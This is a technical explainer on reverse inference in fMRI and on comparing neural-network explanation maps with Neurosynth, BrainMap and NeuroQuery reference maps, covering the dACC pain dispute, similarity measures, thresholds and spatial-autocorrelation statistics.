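Reverse inference means reasoning from activity in a brain region to the mental process or condition behind it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of it in the discussion sections of fMRI papers. The usual argument is that because other studies found region Z active when people used process X, and Z was active in this study, the people in this study must have been using X. This is a fallacy, because Z may be active for other reasons.

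Poldrack's point was that the inference can still provide some evidence, and that Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(X | Z active) = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀)

Here p is the probability of the process before anyone looks at the region, r₁ is how often the region is active when the process is engaged, and r₀ is how often it is active otherwise. The ratio r₁ / r₀, called the Bayes factor, measures how far the activity should shift the odds. By convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. In the example above it is 20 / 15, or 1.33.

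He tried this on one of the best-known links in neuroscience, between language and Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Activity there was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when a comparison involved language, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a comparison involved language should raise that estimate to 69% after learning that the region was active.

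The size of the region also matters. Poldrack got that figure with a cube 20 millimetres wide. A 4-millimetre cube at the same spot gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and a 40-millimetre cube gave 1.7. So for networks that receive averages over parcels, attention to a large parcel is weaker evidence of a mental process than attention to a small one.

A researcher makes a reverse inference when they conclude from high attention in Broca's area that the network has detected language processing. If the people in the scanner were reading, the task already made that conclusion likely, and the attention in Broca's area adds little evidence for it.

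Yarkoni and colleagues built Neurosynth partly to quantify such inferences, and the results sometimes differed sharply from the usual picture. Studies of working memory most consistently reported activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobe), the anterior insula and the dorsal medial frontal cortex. But activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex pointed most selectively to working memory. Pain studies consistently reported activity in some frontal regions, yet activity there made it less likely that a study was about pain, because other studies reported it even more often.

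The Neurosynth website used to call its two maps "forward inference" and "reverse inference" maps. Its developers now write in the FAQ that these names were a mistake, because they belong to maps of probabilities, such as the 6.6% above, and not to maps of z-scores. Older papers use the old names, so a "reverse inference map" from Neurosynth is usually an association map.

### The dispute over the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex

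The website still used those old labels in 2015, when a claim about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) started an argument over which conclusions the maps can support. The dACC is a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Studies of pain, emotion, attention, conflict and many other topics report activity there.

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth, which then covered 10,903 studies, to look for the best psychological account of the region. The uniformity maps for all 21 of their terms included at least some of the region, but only the association maps for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered most of it. They then compared z-scores for "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points along the region. "Pain" was significant at seven points, and its z-score at each of those seven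 was significantly higher than those of the other three terms. "Conflict" was significant at one point, and "executive" and "salience" at none.

In a blog post, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015) disputed Lieberman and Eisenberger's claim that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is selective for pain. They replied on their own blog, and he answered in a second post, *Still not selective*. His main objection was that a z-score measures confidence that an association exists, not the probability of pain. "Pain" appeared in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. Among studies that reported activity at a given dACC voxel, the figure was no more than 10% for most voxels. The highest figure anywhere in the brain, in the posterior insula, was 15 to 20%.

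Neurosynth could also produce maps in which the probability of pain ranged from about 70% to 90%, because it set the prior probability of every term to 50% in Bayes' theorem. This treats rare and common terms equally. A probability of 85% on that scale corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7. With pain's actual frequency of 3.5% as the prior, the same Bayes factor gives a probability of 17%.

Yarkoni also objected to the choice of comparison terms. Lieberman and Eisenberger had left fear, reward and autonomic control (the regulation of functions such as heartbeat and sweating) out of their main analysis, although all three also show robust effects in the dACC in Neurosynth. Yarkoni argued that someone could use the same method to publish a paper showing that the region is selective for fear.

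Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they had set out only to see whether the evidence across studies supported inferring pain from dACC activity, not to compare effect sizes. They regarded fear and autonomic responses as part of the same family of distress-related processes as pain, and so not as competing explanations. By "selective" they meant that pain was a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest, and they considered "preferentially activated" an equally good description. They also noted that Yarkoni and colleagues had used "selectively associated" in 2011 after comparing only three terms.

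The journal then published *Pain in the ACC?*, a letter by Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016), including Yarkoni. Wager and members of his laboratory read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of one of the seven "pain-selective" points. Only 12% were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a later review, gives the letter's figures for other topics: 19% for attention, 12% each for memory and emotion, and 8% for language. Wager and colleagues also cited recordings from individual neurons suggesting that only a small minority of cells in the region respond to pain.

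These percentages also depend heavily on what researchers choose to study. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni wrote that someone who sees dACC activity should guess "motor" before "pain". But "motor" occurs in about 18% of all studies, so even a region with no connection to movement would give it a probability of 18%, well above the 10% for pain. "Motor" is therefore the better guess about what a study examined, but this is poor evidence that the dACC is involved in movement. Seeing dACC activity raises the probability of "pain" from 3.5% to as much as 10%, a Bayes factor of about 3.

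Lieberman and Eisenberger were right that pain studies report parts of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) unusually often, and Yarkoni accepted that Neurosynth could support a loose version of that claim. The data don't show that the region is selective for pain, because most studies that report it are about something else. If a network trained to detect pain produced an explanation map that highlighted the dACC, the map would match Neurosynth's "pain" association map. However, it would look much the same if the network were responding to fear or effort.

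### BrainMap and activation likelihood estimation

Poldrack's figures for Broca's area came from BrainMap, an older database in which people read each paper and record the number of participants, what they did and which conditions the experimenters compared. This avoids many of Neurosynth's mistakes but takes a lot of work. BrainMap is also only partly open, and Magielse, Manoli and colleagues (2025) needed a collaborative use agreement for full access. Their paper, *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography*, started from 7,771 experiments in 2,204 studies.

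Researchers usually analyse BrainMap data with activation likelihood estimation (ALE). Instead of a ball with a hard edge, ALE places a three-dimensional bell curve on each coordinate. The curve is narrower for studies with more participants, since their coordinates are more precise. Each experiment then has a value M at every voxel, which estimates the probability that the experiment's activity was really there. ALE combines the experiments as

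ALE = 1 − (1 − M₁)(1 − M₂)…(1 − Mₙ)

Activation likelihood estimation (ALE) combines the experiments' values at each voxel into the probability that at least one of them had activity there. For example, two experiments with values of 0.01 and 0.02 give 0.0298. The software then compares the result with what coordinates scattered at random through grey matter would give. Magielse and colleagues required at least 17 experiments per topic, a number that earlier simulations had suggested for stable results.

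An ordinary ALE map is the counterpart of Neurosynth's uniformity map. It shows where studies of a topic consistently report activation, including regions where studies of almost any topic do. Two papers could compare the same network with "the meta-analytic map for working memory" and reach opposite conclusions because one used ALE and the other Neurosynth's association test.

### NeuroQuery

NeuroQuery uses the words in a paper to predict where it will report brain activity, instead of running a test at each voxel. Its developers trained the model on 13,459 papers, and it can produce a map from a phrase or a whole paragraph. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* contrasts this with existing methods, including ALE and Neurosynth, which compare reported coordinates with a null hypothesis.

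NeuroQuery's vocabulary has 7,547 terms, several times as many as Neurosynth's. Many are too rare to support a meta-analysis of their own, so the model uses information from related terms. *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* gives the example of "computation" and "addition", for which the model draws on its maps for "calculation" and "arithmetic".

Borrowing from related terms makes NeuroQuery's maps for rare terms less noisy but also less independent. If a network's map for "addition" agrees with NeuroQuery's, much of the agreement may be with studies that never mention addition. NeuroQuery's maps also have to be read differently from association maps, because a high value means that the model predicts reports of activation at that location, and it may also predict them there for other topics.

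### The tools in use now

The Neurosynth website still offers its maps, but the last release of the original database was in July 2018, according to neurostuff's *mkda association*, a documentation page for the successor platform. A "face" map downloaded today therefore leaves out more than eight years of research. In December 2022, the database held 507,891 coordinates from 14,371 studies and offered 1,334 terms, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition and executive functions*.

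Peherstorfer, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics*, note that development has moved to NiMARE, a Python library that includes ALE, Neurosynth's tests and other methods. NiMARE can also calculate the probability of a term using a prior that the user sets. NBCLab's *Appendix II* gives the formulas step by step. In 2025 threads on Neurostars, a neuroimaging help forum, users discuss association maps that failed to load on the old site and server errors in its decoder, which correlates a user's map with many term maps. Researchers still use the original tools. For example, *Neurofunctional Correlates of Emotional Dysregulation*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, used the old Neurosynth code offline.

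Neurosynth Compose, the successor to the website, opened to the public in 2023, according to its developer de la Vega. In *Neurosynth Compose*, Kent, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger database of 37,648 studies and 1,345,780 coordinates, with new papers from the open archive PubMed Central added every month. Software still extracts the coordinates, but it keeps different results from the same paper separate. Users choose which studies and comparisons to include, and NiMARE does the analysis.

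This could allow a fairer test of DeepLight's "face" map. The original Neurosynth map mixes different contrasts, but a researcher could build the new reference map only from experiments that compared faces with places or objects. However, researchers who select the studies after seeing the network's map can bias the reference map towards it, perhaps without meaning to. It would be better to choose the studies beforehand, and Compose keeps a record of each analysis that others can check.

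### What the coordinates leave out

Neurosynth uses words as stand-ins for mental processes. Its developers suggest in the FAQ that the "pain" map may include the amygdala partly because some papers use the word for emotional pain. Magielse and colleagues could not tell how many studies tagged "action" had studied action and how many merely contained the word. When a term names a disorder, the coordinates may come from patients, from healthy controls or from the difference between them. The developers also use judgement to choose the terms. They go through several thousand candidates by hand, keep those that seem to have psychological or anatomical content, and admit that they're "not very principled about this".

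The original database also mixes increases and decreases in activity. According to the developers' FAQ, the software treats anything in a table that looks like a coordinate as an activation, so a region that becomes less active during a memory task counts the same as one that becomes more active. Yarkoni and colleagues found that decreases made up a small share of published results and had little effect on the maps overall. The effect could still be large for a region that tasks mostly suppress.

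Coordinates don't record the size of an effect. A peak that barely passed a study's threshold gets the same ball as a very strong one, and in Neurosynth a study of 10 people counts as much as a study of 1,000. A weak effect that falls just short of the threshold in every study is lost. Such effects can be found with NeuroVault, an online archive where researchers deposit whole statistical maps, including the values below the threshold. The missing effect sizes affect any numerical comparison with an explanation map. A network's scores measure how much each voxel contributed to the output, whereas Neurosynth's z-scores measure how reliably papers report it, so a region can easily be high on one scale and low on the other.

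Neurosynth's locations are also imprecise. Its automatic detection of whether a paper used Talairach or MNI coordinates, which determines whether they are converted, is correct only about 80% of the time. The 10-millimetre radius around each coordinate also produces a ball larger than the amygdala. The developers advise against strong conclusions about fine localisation, so researchers can't use Neurosynth to determine which part of the amygdala a network attends to.

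Researchers' expectations also bias what they look for and publish. If everyone expects emotion to involve the amygdala, emotion researchers will examine it more closely and report results there that they would consider too weak to report elsewhere. The FAQ calls this "unquestionably a huge problem", but argues that it affects individual studies and other kinds of meta-analysis just as much. The association test doesn't remove this bias, because the extra amygdala reports occur in emotion studies and not in the others, which is the pattern the test detects.

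### Regions that scans often miss

Published coordinates are also unevenly spread because scans don't always cover the whole brain. The cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the head beneath the rest of the brain, is the clearest case. Magielse and colleagues explain that researchers have often shifted the field of view up and forward to get better images of the frontal lobes, which cuts off the lower cerebellum. Many then reported peaks in the upper part that remained in view. Only about half of the 2,204 BrainMap studies had any peak in or just around the cerebellum, and those peaks were heavily concentrated at the top. Neurosynth showed almost the same pattern.

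This undermines any test that assumes reported coordinates are spread evenly. If, whatever they study, researchers report the upper cerebellum far more often than the lower part, ordinary ALE will find "convergence" in the upper part for almost any topic. Magielse and colleagues instead estimated how often the literature as a whole reports each cerebellar voxel and drew random coordinates from that uneven distribution. They counted a topic as converging only where its studies converged more than the random coordinates did. Across BrainMap and Neurosynth, 54 of 138 topics or terms passed this test somewhere in the cerebellum. When they repeated the analysis on subsets of the studies, movement had the most consistent locations, followed by language and working memory.

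The correction can't separate poor coverage from real activity. A part of the cerebellum that is involved in most tasks will have a high baseline, so every topic needs more evidence there. The correction also can't recover signals from tissue that was outside the scan.

Neurosynth's association test partly corrects for missing coverage, which lowers the reporting rate in studies with and without the term alike. The correction works less well if some fields scan the cerebellum more carefully than others, as researchers who study movement might. In the 2011 procedure, Yarkoni and colleagues also excluded every voxel that fewer than 3% of studies reported, to keep the chi-square test reliable. A poorly covered region may therefore be blank on the map because the procedure never tested it. If a network's explanation map highlights the lower cerebellum and the reference map shows nothing there,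 the mismatch is not evidence that the network is wrong.

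## How the two maps are compared

An explanation map and a reference map are both lists of values, one for each voxel or parcel, so software can compare them quickly. The way researchers prepare the maps heavily affects the result, and can make the same pair look like a close match or a poor one.

### Measures of similarity

Suppose a network recognises when people are looking at faces. The table shows invented scores for eight parcels next to invented z-scores from a "face" association map. A negative score means the parcel counted against "face".

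| Parcel | Network's score | Reference z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Right fusiform gyrus | 9 | 8 |
| Left fusiform gyrus | 2 | 6 |
| Amygdala | 3 | 5 |
| Early visual cortex | 6 | 2 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 5 | 1 |
| Motor cortex | 0 | 0 |
| Auditory cortex | −2 | −2 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | −7 | −4 |

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the two columns rise and fall together:

r = Σ(eᵢ − ē)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(eᵢ − ē)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

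Here eᵢ is the network's score for parcel i, mᵢ is the reference value, and ē and m̄ are the two averages, both 2 in this example. The numerator is 116 and the two sums under the square root are 176 and 118, so r is about 0.80. The highest possible value is 1, and −1 means the maps are exact opposites. Multiplying a whole map by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves r unchanged, so researchers can correlate attention weights that add up to 1 with z-scores of 10 or more.

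**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It gives 0.79 here. If the right fusiform gyrus scored 90 instead of 9, Pearson's r would drop to 0.66, but the rank correlation would stay the same. This makes it safer for explanation maps with a few extreme values. Its weakness is that it depends on the exact order of the parcels. *MAC-Net* (2026), a paper on a network that predicts cognitive function from task scans, reports that the broad distribution of important features was more reproducible than their exact order. Importance can shift between highly correlated features while the predictions barely change.

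**Dice overlap** compares maps after a threshold has reduced each one to a set of highlighted voxels or parcels:

Dice = 2 × (number highlighted in both) / (number highlighted in one + number highlighted in the other)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. It has the same formula as the F1 score, which Thomas and colleagues used for DeepLight.

**Mutual information** measures how much the value in one map reduces uncertainty about the value in the other:

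I = Σ p(e, m) log₂ [p(e, m) / (p(e) p(m))]

The sum runs over every combination of values, and p is the share of parcels with that value or combination. Continuous values must be binned first, and the number of bins affects the result. Mutual information can detect relationships that a correlation misses, but it doesn't distinguish agreement from opposition. It is 0.95 bits if both maps highlight the same five of the eight parcels, and also if the network's map highlights only the three parcels that the reference map leaves blank, although the Dice overlap is then 0.

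### Space, resolution and mask

Before researchers can calculate any of these, they have to match each value in one map with a value in the other. DeepLight's scans were already in MNI space, like the Neurosynth maps. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, instead moved the Neurosynth maps onto each person's brain. This preserves the person's anatomy but can't add individual detail to a map that pools thousands of studies.

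The two maps also rarely have the same resolution. *SIM* describes a transformer that divides the surface of each hemisphere into 1,280 triangular patches. The developers drew its attention maps by giving every point in a patch the same weight, which spread 1,280 values over 40,962 points. The resulting map contains no more information than the original 1,280 values, although it looks more detailed. It therefore makes sense to reduce the finer map to the coarser resolution, or to average both maps within the regions of the same atlas.

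Adding up the scores in a region can rank regions differently from averaging them. A region of 200 voxels that score 0.1 each has a higher total (20) than a region of 50 voxels that score 0.3 each (15), but a lower average. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026), a study of decoding what people see, uses totals and scales them so that all regions together add up to 1. Munroe and colleagues describe work on Alzheimer's disease that reported both totals and averages, because regions differ in size. A Neurosynth z-score doesn't grow with the size of a region, so it is fairer to compare it with averages.

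The input can also change what a score means. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, the network receives values standardised within each region, so the scores reflect the pattern of activity inside a region and not its average level. Published coordinates mostly mark places where the level of activity rose, so a region could be informative to this network without appearing in a results table.

The researcher then chooses a mask, the part of the brain over which to compare the maps. Often the atlas has already limited this choice. Mesa-Rodríguez, Estevez-Rams and Kantz (2026), in *Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain*, used a 360-parcel atlas that covers only the cortex, so it leaves out the amygdala and hippocampus, which dominate the Neurosynth map for "emotion".

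Their study also shows how much a mask can change a correlation. They measured how predictable each parcel's signal was during each task, then compared the result with GLM maps of the same task. Across all 360 parcels, the rank correlation was between 0.17 and 0.45, depending on the task. When they included only the networks they expected a task to involve, it was 0.47 for movement, 0.59 for emotion and 0.67 for working memory. For the language task, it was −0.06 across three expected networks, but 0.66 in the auditory network alone.

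Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that about 300 parcels were unrelated to the task and contributed only noise. That justifies the mask for testing whether two methods agree on how strongly the relevant parcels respond, but it is a poor choice for checking a network because it hides any reliance on regions outside the expected ones.

Singh and colleagues chose voxels by how well a model predicted them, so the selection didn't depend on published results. Voxel selection can still change the correlation considerably. In a follow-up experiment with one person, they compared their model's maps with responses to specially written stories. The average correlation was 0.16 over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which voxels were included.

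### Negative values

Attention weights are never negative, because softmax makes them all positive. Many saliency maps have no negative values either. *Many Brains, One Geometry* takes absolute values, and *Rhamba* (2026), which describes a network for resting scans, squares the scores. The attention-based maps in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026) are non-negative by construction. *MAC-Net* warns that its absolute scores show how sensitive the model is to a feature, not the direction of the effect. Neurosynth's association maps do have negative values, so researchers often compare an unsigned map with a signed one.

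For the eight parcels above, Pearson's r depends on the treatment of the signs as follows:

| Treatment | r |
|---|---|
| Keep the signs in both maps | 0.80 |
| Set negative values to zero in both maps | 0.65 |
| Take absolute values in both maps | 0.50 |
| Take absolute values in the network's map only | 0.18 |

The first and last rows use the same network and the same literature. Most of the drop in r comes from the parahippocampal gyrus, a region that responds to places. It counted strongly against "face" in the network, with a score of −7, and its z-score in the reference map is also negative, so the signed maps match there. Taking the absolute value changes the −7 to 7, the second-highest score in the network's map, and creates a large mismatch. If the researcher also sets the negative reference values to zero, r recovers only to 0.34.

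It also matters whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging the voxels in a parcel. If half the voxels score 3 and the other half score −3, their average is 0 and the parcel looks irrelevant. If the researcher takes absolute values first, the average is 3 and the parcel looks important.

Thomas and colleagues kept only the positive values in both maps because negative values mean different things in the two maps. A negative score in DeepLight's "face" map was evidence for a body, a place or a tool. A negative z-score in Neurosynth means that papers using the word "face" report the voxel less often than other papers do. The parahippocampal gyrus might well be negative in both maps, but the two kinds of negative value won't necessarily coincide. Dropping the negative values loses some real agreement, but it is still the most defensible of the four treatments. It requires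 signed maps, so a researcher with an unsigned map has to go back to the model and compute a signed one.

### Thresholds

A threshold turns a map into a set of highlighted regions, which is easier to show in a figure and describe in words. The next table gives the Dice overlap for the same eight parcels. In the middle column, the researcher keeps the same number of parcels from each map. In the last column, the researcher always keeps the reference map's three parcels with z-scores above 3.

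| Parcels kept from the network's map | Dice, same number from the reference | Dice, reference cut at z > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With one parcel or five, the match in the middle column is perfect. With three, the maps share only the right fusiform gyrus, because the early visual and orbitofrontal cortex ranked next in the network's map, while the left fusiform gyrus and the amygdala ranked next in the literature. A researcher could honestly report any of these figures. The perfect score with five parcels is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two sets that each cover more than half the brain must overlap.

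The last column is closer to common practice, in which researchers threshold the explanation map at a percentile and the reference map at a significance level. The two maps then keep different numbers of voxels, which alone limits the score. If the explanation map keeps 10% of the brain's voxels and the reference map keeps 3%, the Dice overlap can't exceed 2 × 3 / (10 + 3), or 0.46, even if the explanation map covers every voxel in the reference map.

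Researchers rarely have a strong reason for choosing a particular percentile. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) describes a network that predicts age from the strength of each region's connection with the hippocampus. It keeps the top 20% of values in the network's saliency map and in an average connectivity map, then overlays the two. It interprets regions that appear in only one map as a sign that the network provides information beyond connectivity. That may be true, but a region in the top 19% of one map and the top 21% of the other would also appear in only one. Comparing the full maps, or repeating the overlap at several thresholds, would show whether the differences are real.

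Thomas and colleagues repeated their comparison at several thresholds. They cut the maps from DeepLight and the two older decoding methods at the 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and tried four significance levels for the GLM. The ranking of the methods was generally stable, which makes it less likely that DeepLight beat the GLM on faces, bodies and places only because of a favorable threshold.

### Averaging over people

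Most published explanation maps are averages. *Rhamba* squared the scores, smoothed them, averaged them over time, and then combined them across people and five training runs into one group map. It included only people whom the network classified correctly, and displayed only the top percentile of values.

Squaring before averaging can change which region ranks first. Suppose region A scores 2 in each of two people, while region B scores 3 in one and 0 in the other. Region A has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. After squaring, the averages are 4 for A and 4.5 for B, so B ranks first even though it scored above 0 in only one person.

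A group map can also match the literature better than any individual's map. If the reference map highlights the fusiform gyrus and the amygdala, and the network relies on the fusiform gyrus in half the people and the amygdala in the other half, each person's map has a Dice overlap of 0.67 with the reference. The group map contains both regions and scores 1. Averaging helps remove noise, but a study that aims to explain individual predictions also needs to score individual maps. *SIM* averaged its attention maps over the test group for a single three-second film clip, and notes that it had not yet explored whether attention varies meaningfully between people.

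### Testing terms chosen in advance

In the strictest comparison, the researcher fixes the reference term before looking at the explanation map and computes that map from people's scans. In SLIM-Brain, Wang and colleagues instead fed Neurosynth's "ADHD" map into the network and computed integrated gradients on it, with an all-zero image as the baseline. Any voxel that is zero in the Neurosynth map must then also be zero in the explanation map, so some of the overlap follows from the formula.

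In the DeepLight study, Thomas and colleagues took their terms from the labels. They used the association maps for "body", "face", "place" and "tools", and selected regions from each in which they expected a positive response. They chose the parahippocampal gyrus for places, and for tools, part of the left temporal lobe and the left postcentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that processes touch. The explanation maps came from the 30 test participants and covered 5 to 15 seconds after the start of each block, when the haemodynamic response should be strongest.

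DeepLight's group maps included most of the expected regions, and it was the only method to find the postcentral gyrus for bodies. Every method found the parahippocampal gyrus for places but missed the left postcentral gyrus for tools. DeepLight also missed the left fusiform face area, so Thomas and colleagues were too generous in concluding that it had accurately linked every expected region with its category.

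In their review, Munroe and colleagues judged that DeepLight's group maps generally matched Neurosynth for bodies and faces, but less so for places and tools. DeepLight recognised places best, with 76.0% of volumes correct against 68.3% overall, and bodies worst, with 62.4%. If Munroe and colleagues are right, a better match with Neurosynth did not go with better recognition. Thomas and colleagues were more positive about places because they looked for one expected region and found it. Both readings can be reasonable, since the group comparison was visual and had no agreed standard for a match.

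The overlap scores are firmer evidence, and the most informative ones show a change over time. Thomas and colleagues averaged the test participants' maps at each time point in a block and scored these group maps against the reference maps. DeepLight's predictions of what the person was seeing were uncertain at the start of a block. As they became more certain, its maps for faces and places overlapped more with the reference maps, and relevance in the expected regions began to peak about 5 seconds into the block. Thomas and colleagues used the same network, reference map and percentile throughout, so the rise in overlap can't be due to any of these. The timing fits the delay of the haemodynamic response, which suggests that the maps followed the brain's response to the pictures.

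Choosing a Neurosynth term is harder when the label has no exact equivalent there. Singh and colleagues faced this problem with QA-35, a model that predicts brain activity from language. For each ten-word stretch of a set of stories, a language model answered 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions a specific location. A linear model then predicted the fMRI signal in each voxel from the answers. The weights for one question across all voxels form a map of where the brain responds to that kind of content.

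They searched Neurosynth's terms by hand and found a plausible match for 27 of the 35 questions. They then correlated each pair of maps in three people, using the 10% of voxels that QA-35 predicted best. The average correlation was 0.17, and 26 of the 27 correlations were positive. In a permutation test, the probability of an average this high arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

These results support a real but small agreement, since a correlation of 0.17 means that one map accounts for about 3% of the variance in the other. Singh and colleagues point out that poor matches between questions and terms probably lowered the correlation. For example, they asked whether a story mentions time, whereas Neurosynth's studies may concern the timing of actions. Individual differences also limit the correlation. Within the study, one person's maps had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the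 combined maps of the other two. The comparison would be stronger evidence for the individual maps if each one matched its own term better than it matched the other 26.

QA-35 predicts the brain's response from the text and has no attention map. Its weights belong to a forward model, like those of a GLM, so the figure of 0.17 can't serve as a benchmark for attention maps.

Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues also worked without an attention map or a neural network. They converted the signal in each parcel into a string of zeros (below its average) and ones (above it), and measured how unpredictable the string was. They called parcels with unusually predictable signals "active". The scans came from 153 people in the Human Connectome Project. In the emotion task, people saw a face or a shape and chose which of two others matched it. The faces looked angry or afraid.

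For each task, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues selected Neurosynth terms that fitted its components and kept voxels with a z-score above 3. For the emotion task, they chose "emotion", "emotional faces" and "visual". The active parcels looked more like the "visual" map than the "emotion" map, but this was judged by eye, without a correlation or overlap score. Visual regions made up 57% of the active parcels.

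One reason for this result is that the atlas excluded the amygdala and hippocampus, so the central part of the "emotion" map had nothing to match. Another is that the emotion task consists largely of looking at pictures. A network trained to recognise this task could produce the same pattern by detecting visual processing rather than emotion.

The choice of terms also depended partly on the maps being tested. Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues included "visual" because visual areas were prominent in their own maps and absent from the maps for the other terms. The addition makes sense because Neurosynth's association test removes regions that are active in most experiments. But when researchers add a term to account for what their own map shows, the map is likely to match that term, so a good match is a weaker test.

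### Term ranking

Term ranking drops the fixed term altogether. The analyst correlates one map with many term maps and reads off the best matches. Wang, Janet and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns*, provide a clear example, although their map came from a GLM and not from a neural network. Their procedure was as follows:

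1. They combined scans of 619 people who saw unpleasant pictures and either just looked or tried to reinterpret them so as to feel less bad. A GLM then mapped where the difference in activity between the two conditions was related to how well people reduced their negative feelings. They did not threshold this map.
2. They took Neurosynth's default set of terms and removed those that don't name a mental process, such as "stimulation" and "method", and those that name anatomy, such as "cortex" and "gyrus". This left 25.
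3. They used NiMARE to calculate the Pearson correlation between their map and the map for each remaining term, and ranked the results.
4. They repeated the ranking for Gradient 1, a map from other people's resting scans that runs from sensory regions to regions that combine many kinds of information.

Both maps correlated highly with memory for facts and events, decision-making, social cognition, negative emotion and language. Wang, Janet and colleagues concluded that Gradient 1 and successful emotion regulation share a cognitive signature.

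Removing terms such as "cortex" is sensible, because they don't describe mental processes. But a process missing from the analyst's list can't appear in the result, and a ranking of 25 terms always puts one first, even if none of them describes the map well. The method is unbiased only in the sense that nobody picks the top term by hand, although Wang, Janet and colleagues describe it as allowing "unbiased inference".

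The similarity between their two rankings is also weaker evidence than it seems. They had already found that people regulated their emotions better when their brain activity shifted further towards the Gradient 1 pattern. The map of regulation success was therefore likely to resemble Gradient 1, and similar maps tend to correlate with the same terms. Correlating the two maps directly would have been a simpler way to measure their resemblance.

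*SIM* applies term ranking to real attention maps by comparing six attention heads with 50 Neurosynth topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. The attention maps came from a dialogue scene in the film *Ocean's Eleven*. The developers did not name an expected topic for any head. The analysis produced 300 correlations, and each head was certain to have a best match. Because a film scene involves sight, sound, speech, memory and emotion, many of the topics would have seemed reasonable matches to a reader.

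Term ranking is a good way to generate ideas about a map that nobody knows how to interpret. It can also make a fixed-term test stricter if the researcher names the expected term before ranking, then reports its rank and how far it scores above the other terms. For a face-recognition network, a list that includes "visual", "place" and "attention" would show whether the explanation map matches "face" in particular or almost any study in which people look at pictures.

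## How much agreement to expect by chance

Two unrelated brain maps can still correlate at 0.25 or more. Most software reports a p-value with the correlation, which is meant to be the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero by chance. For brain maps this p-value is usually far too small, because the formula treats every voxel or parcel as an independent observation.

### Why the ordinary p-value is too small

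The usual test converts a correlation r between n pairs of values into

t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

and looks up how often a t that large occurs when the pairs are independent. Suppose an explanation map and a Neurosynth map correlate at 0.25 over 360 parcels. Then t is 4.9 and p is about 0.000002. But neighbouring parcels tend to have similar values, a property called spatial autocorrelation. If the 360 parcels contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, t drops to 1.4 and p rises to about 0.18.

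Statisticians call the 30 the effective sample size. A standard approximation is

1 / n_eff ≈ (1 / n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the correlation that smoothness creates between parcels i and j in one map, and bᵢⱼ is the same for the other map. If the 360 parcels formed 30 blocks of 12, with identical values inside each block and no relation between blocks, the double sum would be 30 × 12² = 4,320 and n_eff would be 30. The formula multiplies a by b, so the problem arises only when both maps are smooth. If either map had no autocorrelation, n_eff would be 360 and the ordinary p-value would be about right.

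Both maps are usually smooth. Autocorrelation in brain maps typically extends over tens of millimetres, according to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025). Some of it is biological, because features such as gene expression change gradually across the cortex, and some comes from smoothing the images. Neurosynth adds more by drawing a ball around every coordinate.

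Averaging voxels into parcels doesn't solve the problem. *Null map performance* (2026), a benchmark from the developers of the brain-map comparison toolbox NiSpace, puts the effective degrees of freedom (n_eff − 2) at roughly 10 for realistic maps, whether the atlas has 70 parcels or 400. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary test over 360 parcels. Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues found whole-cortex correlations of 0.17 to 0.45 between signal predictability and GLM maps, which would all pass the ordinary test but fall short of 0.58.

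Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, measured the error by correlating pairs of random maps that were as smooth as a real map of the cortex. Under the ordinary test, 91% of the pairs were significant at the 5% level. The researchers also retested a correlation of −0.43, over 180 parcels, between the main pattern of gene expression and distance from the primary visual cortex. The ordinary test gave a p-value of about 2 in a billion, while a test against random maps of matching smoothness gave 0.25.

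Some papers still report such p-values. *Functional contrast across the gray-white matter boundary* (2025), for example, reports a correlation of −0.41 between two maps of 360 cortical regions, with p = 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.02 with an effective sample size of 30, and about 0.19 with 10 degrees of freedom.

### Building random maps that are smooth

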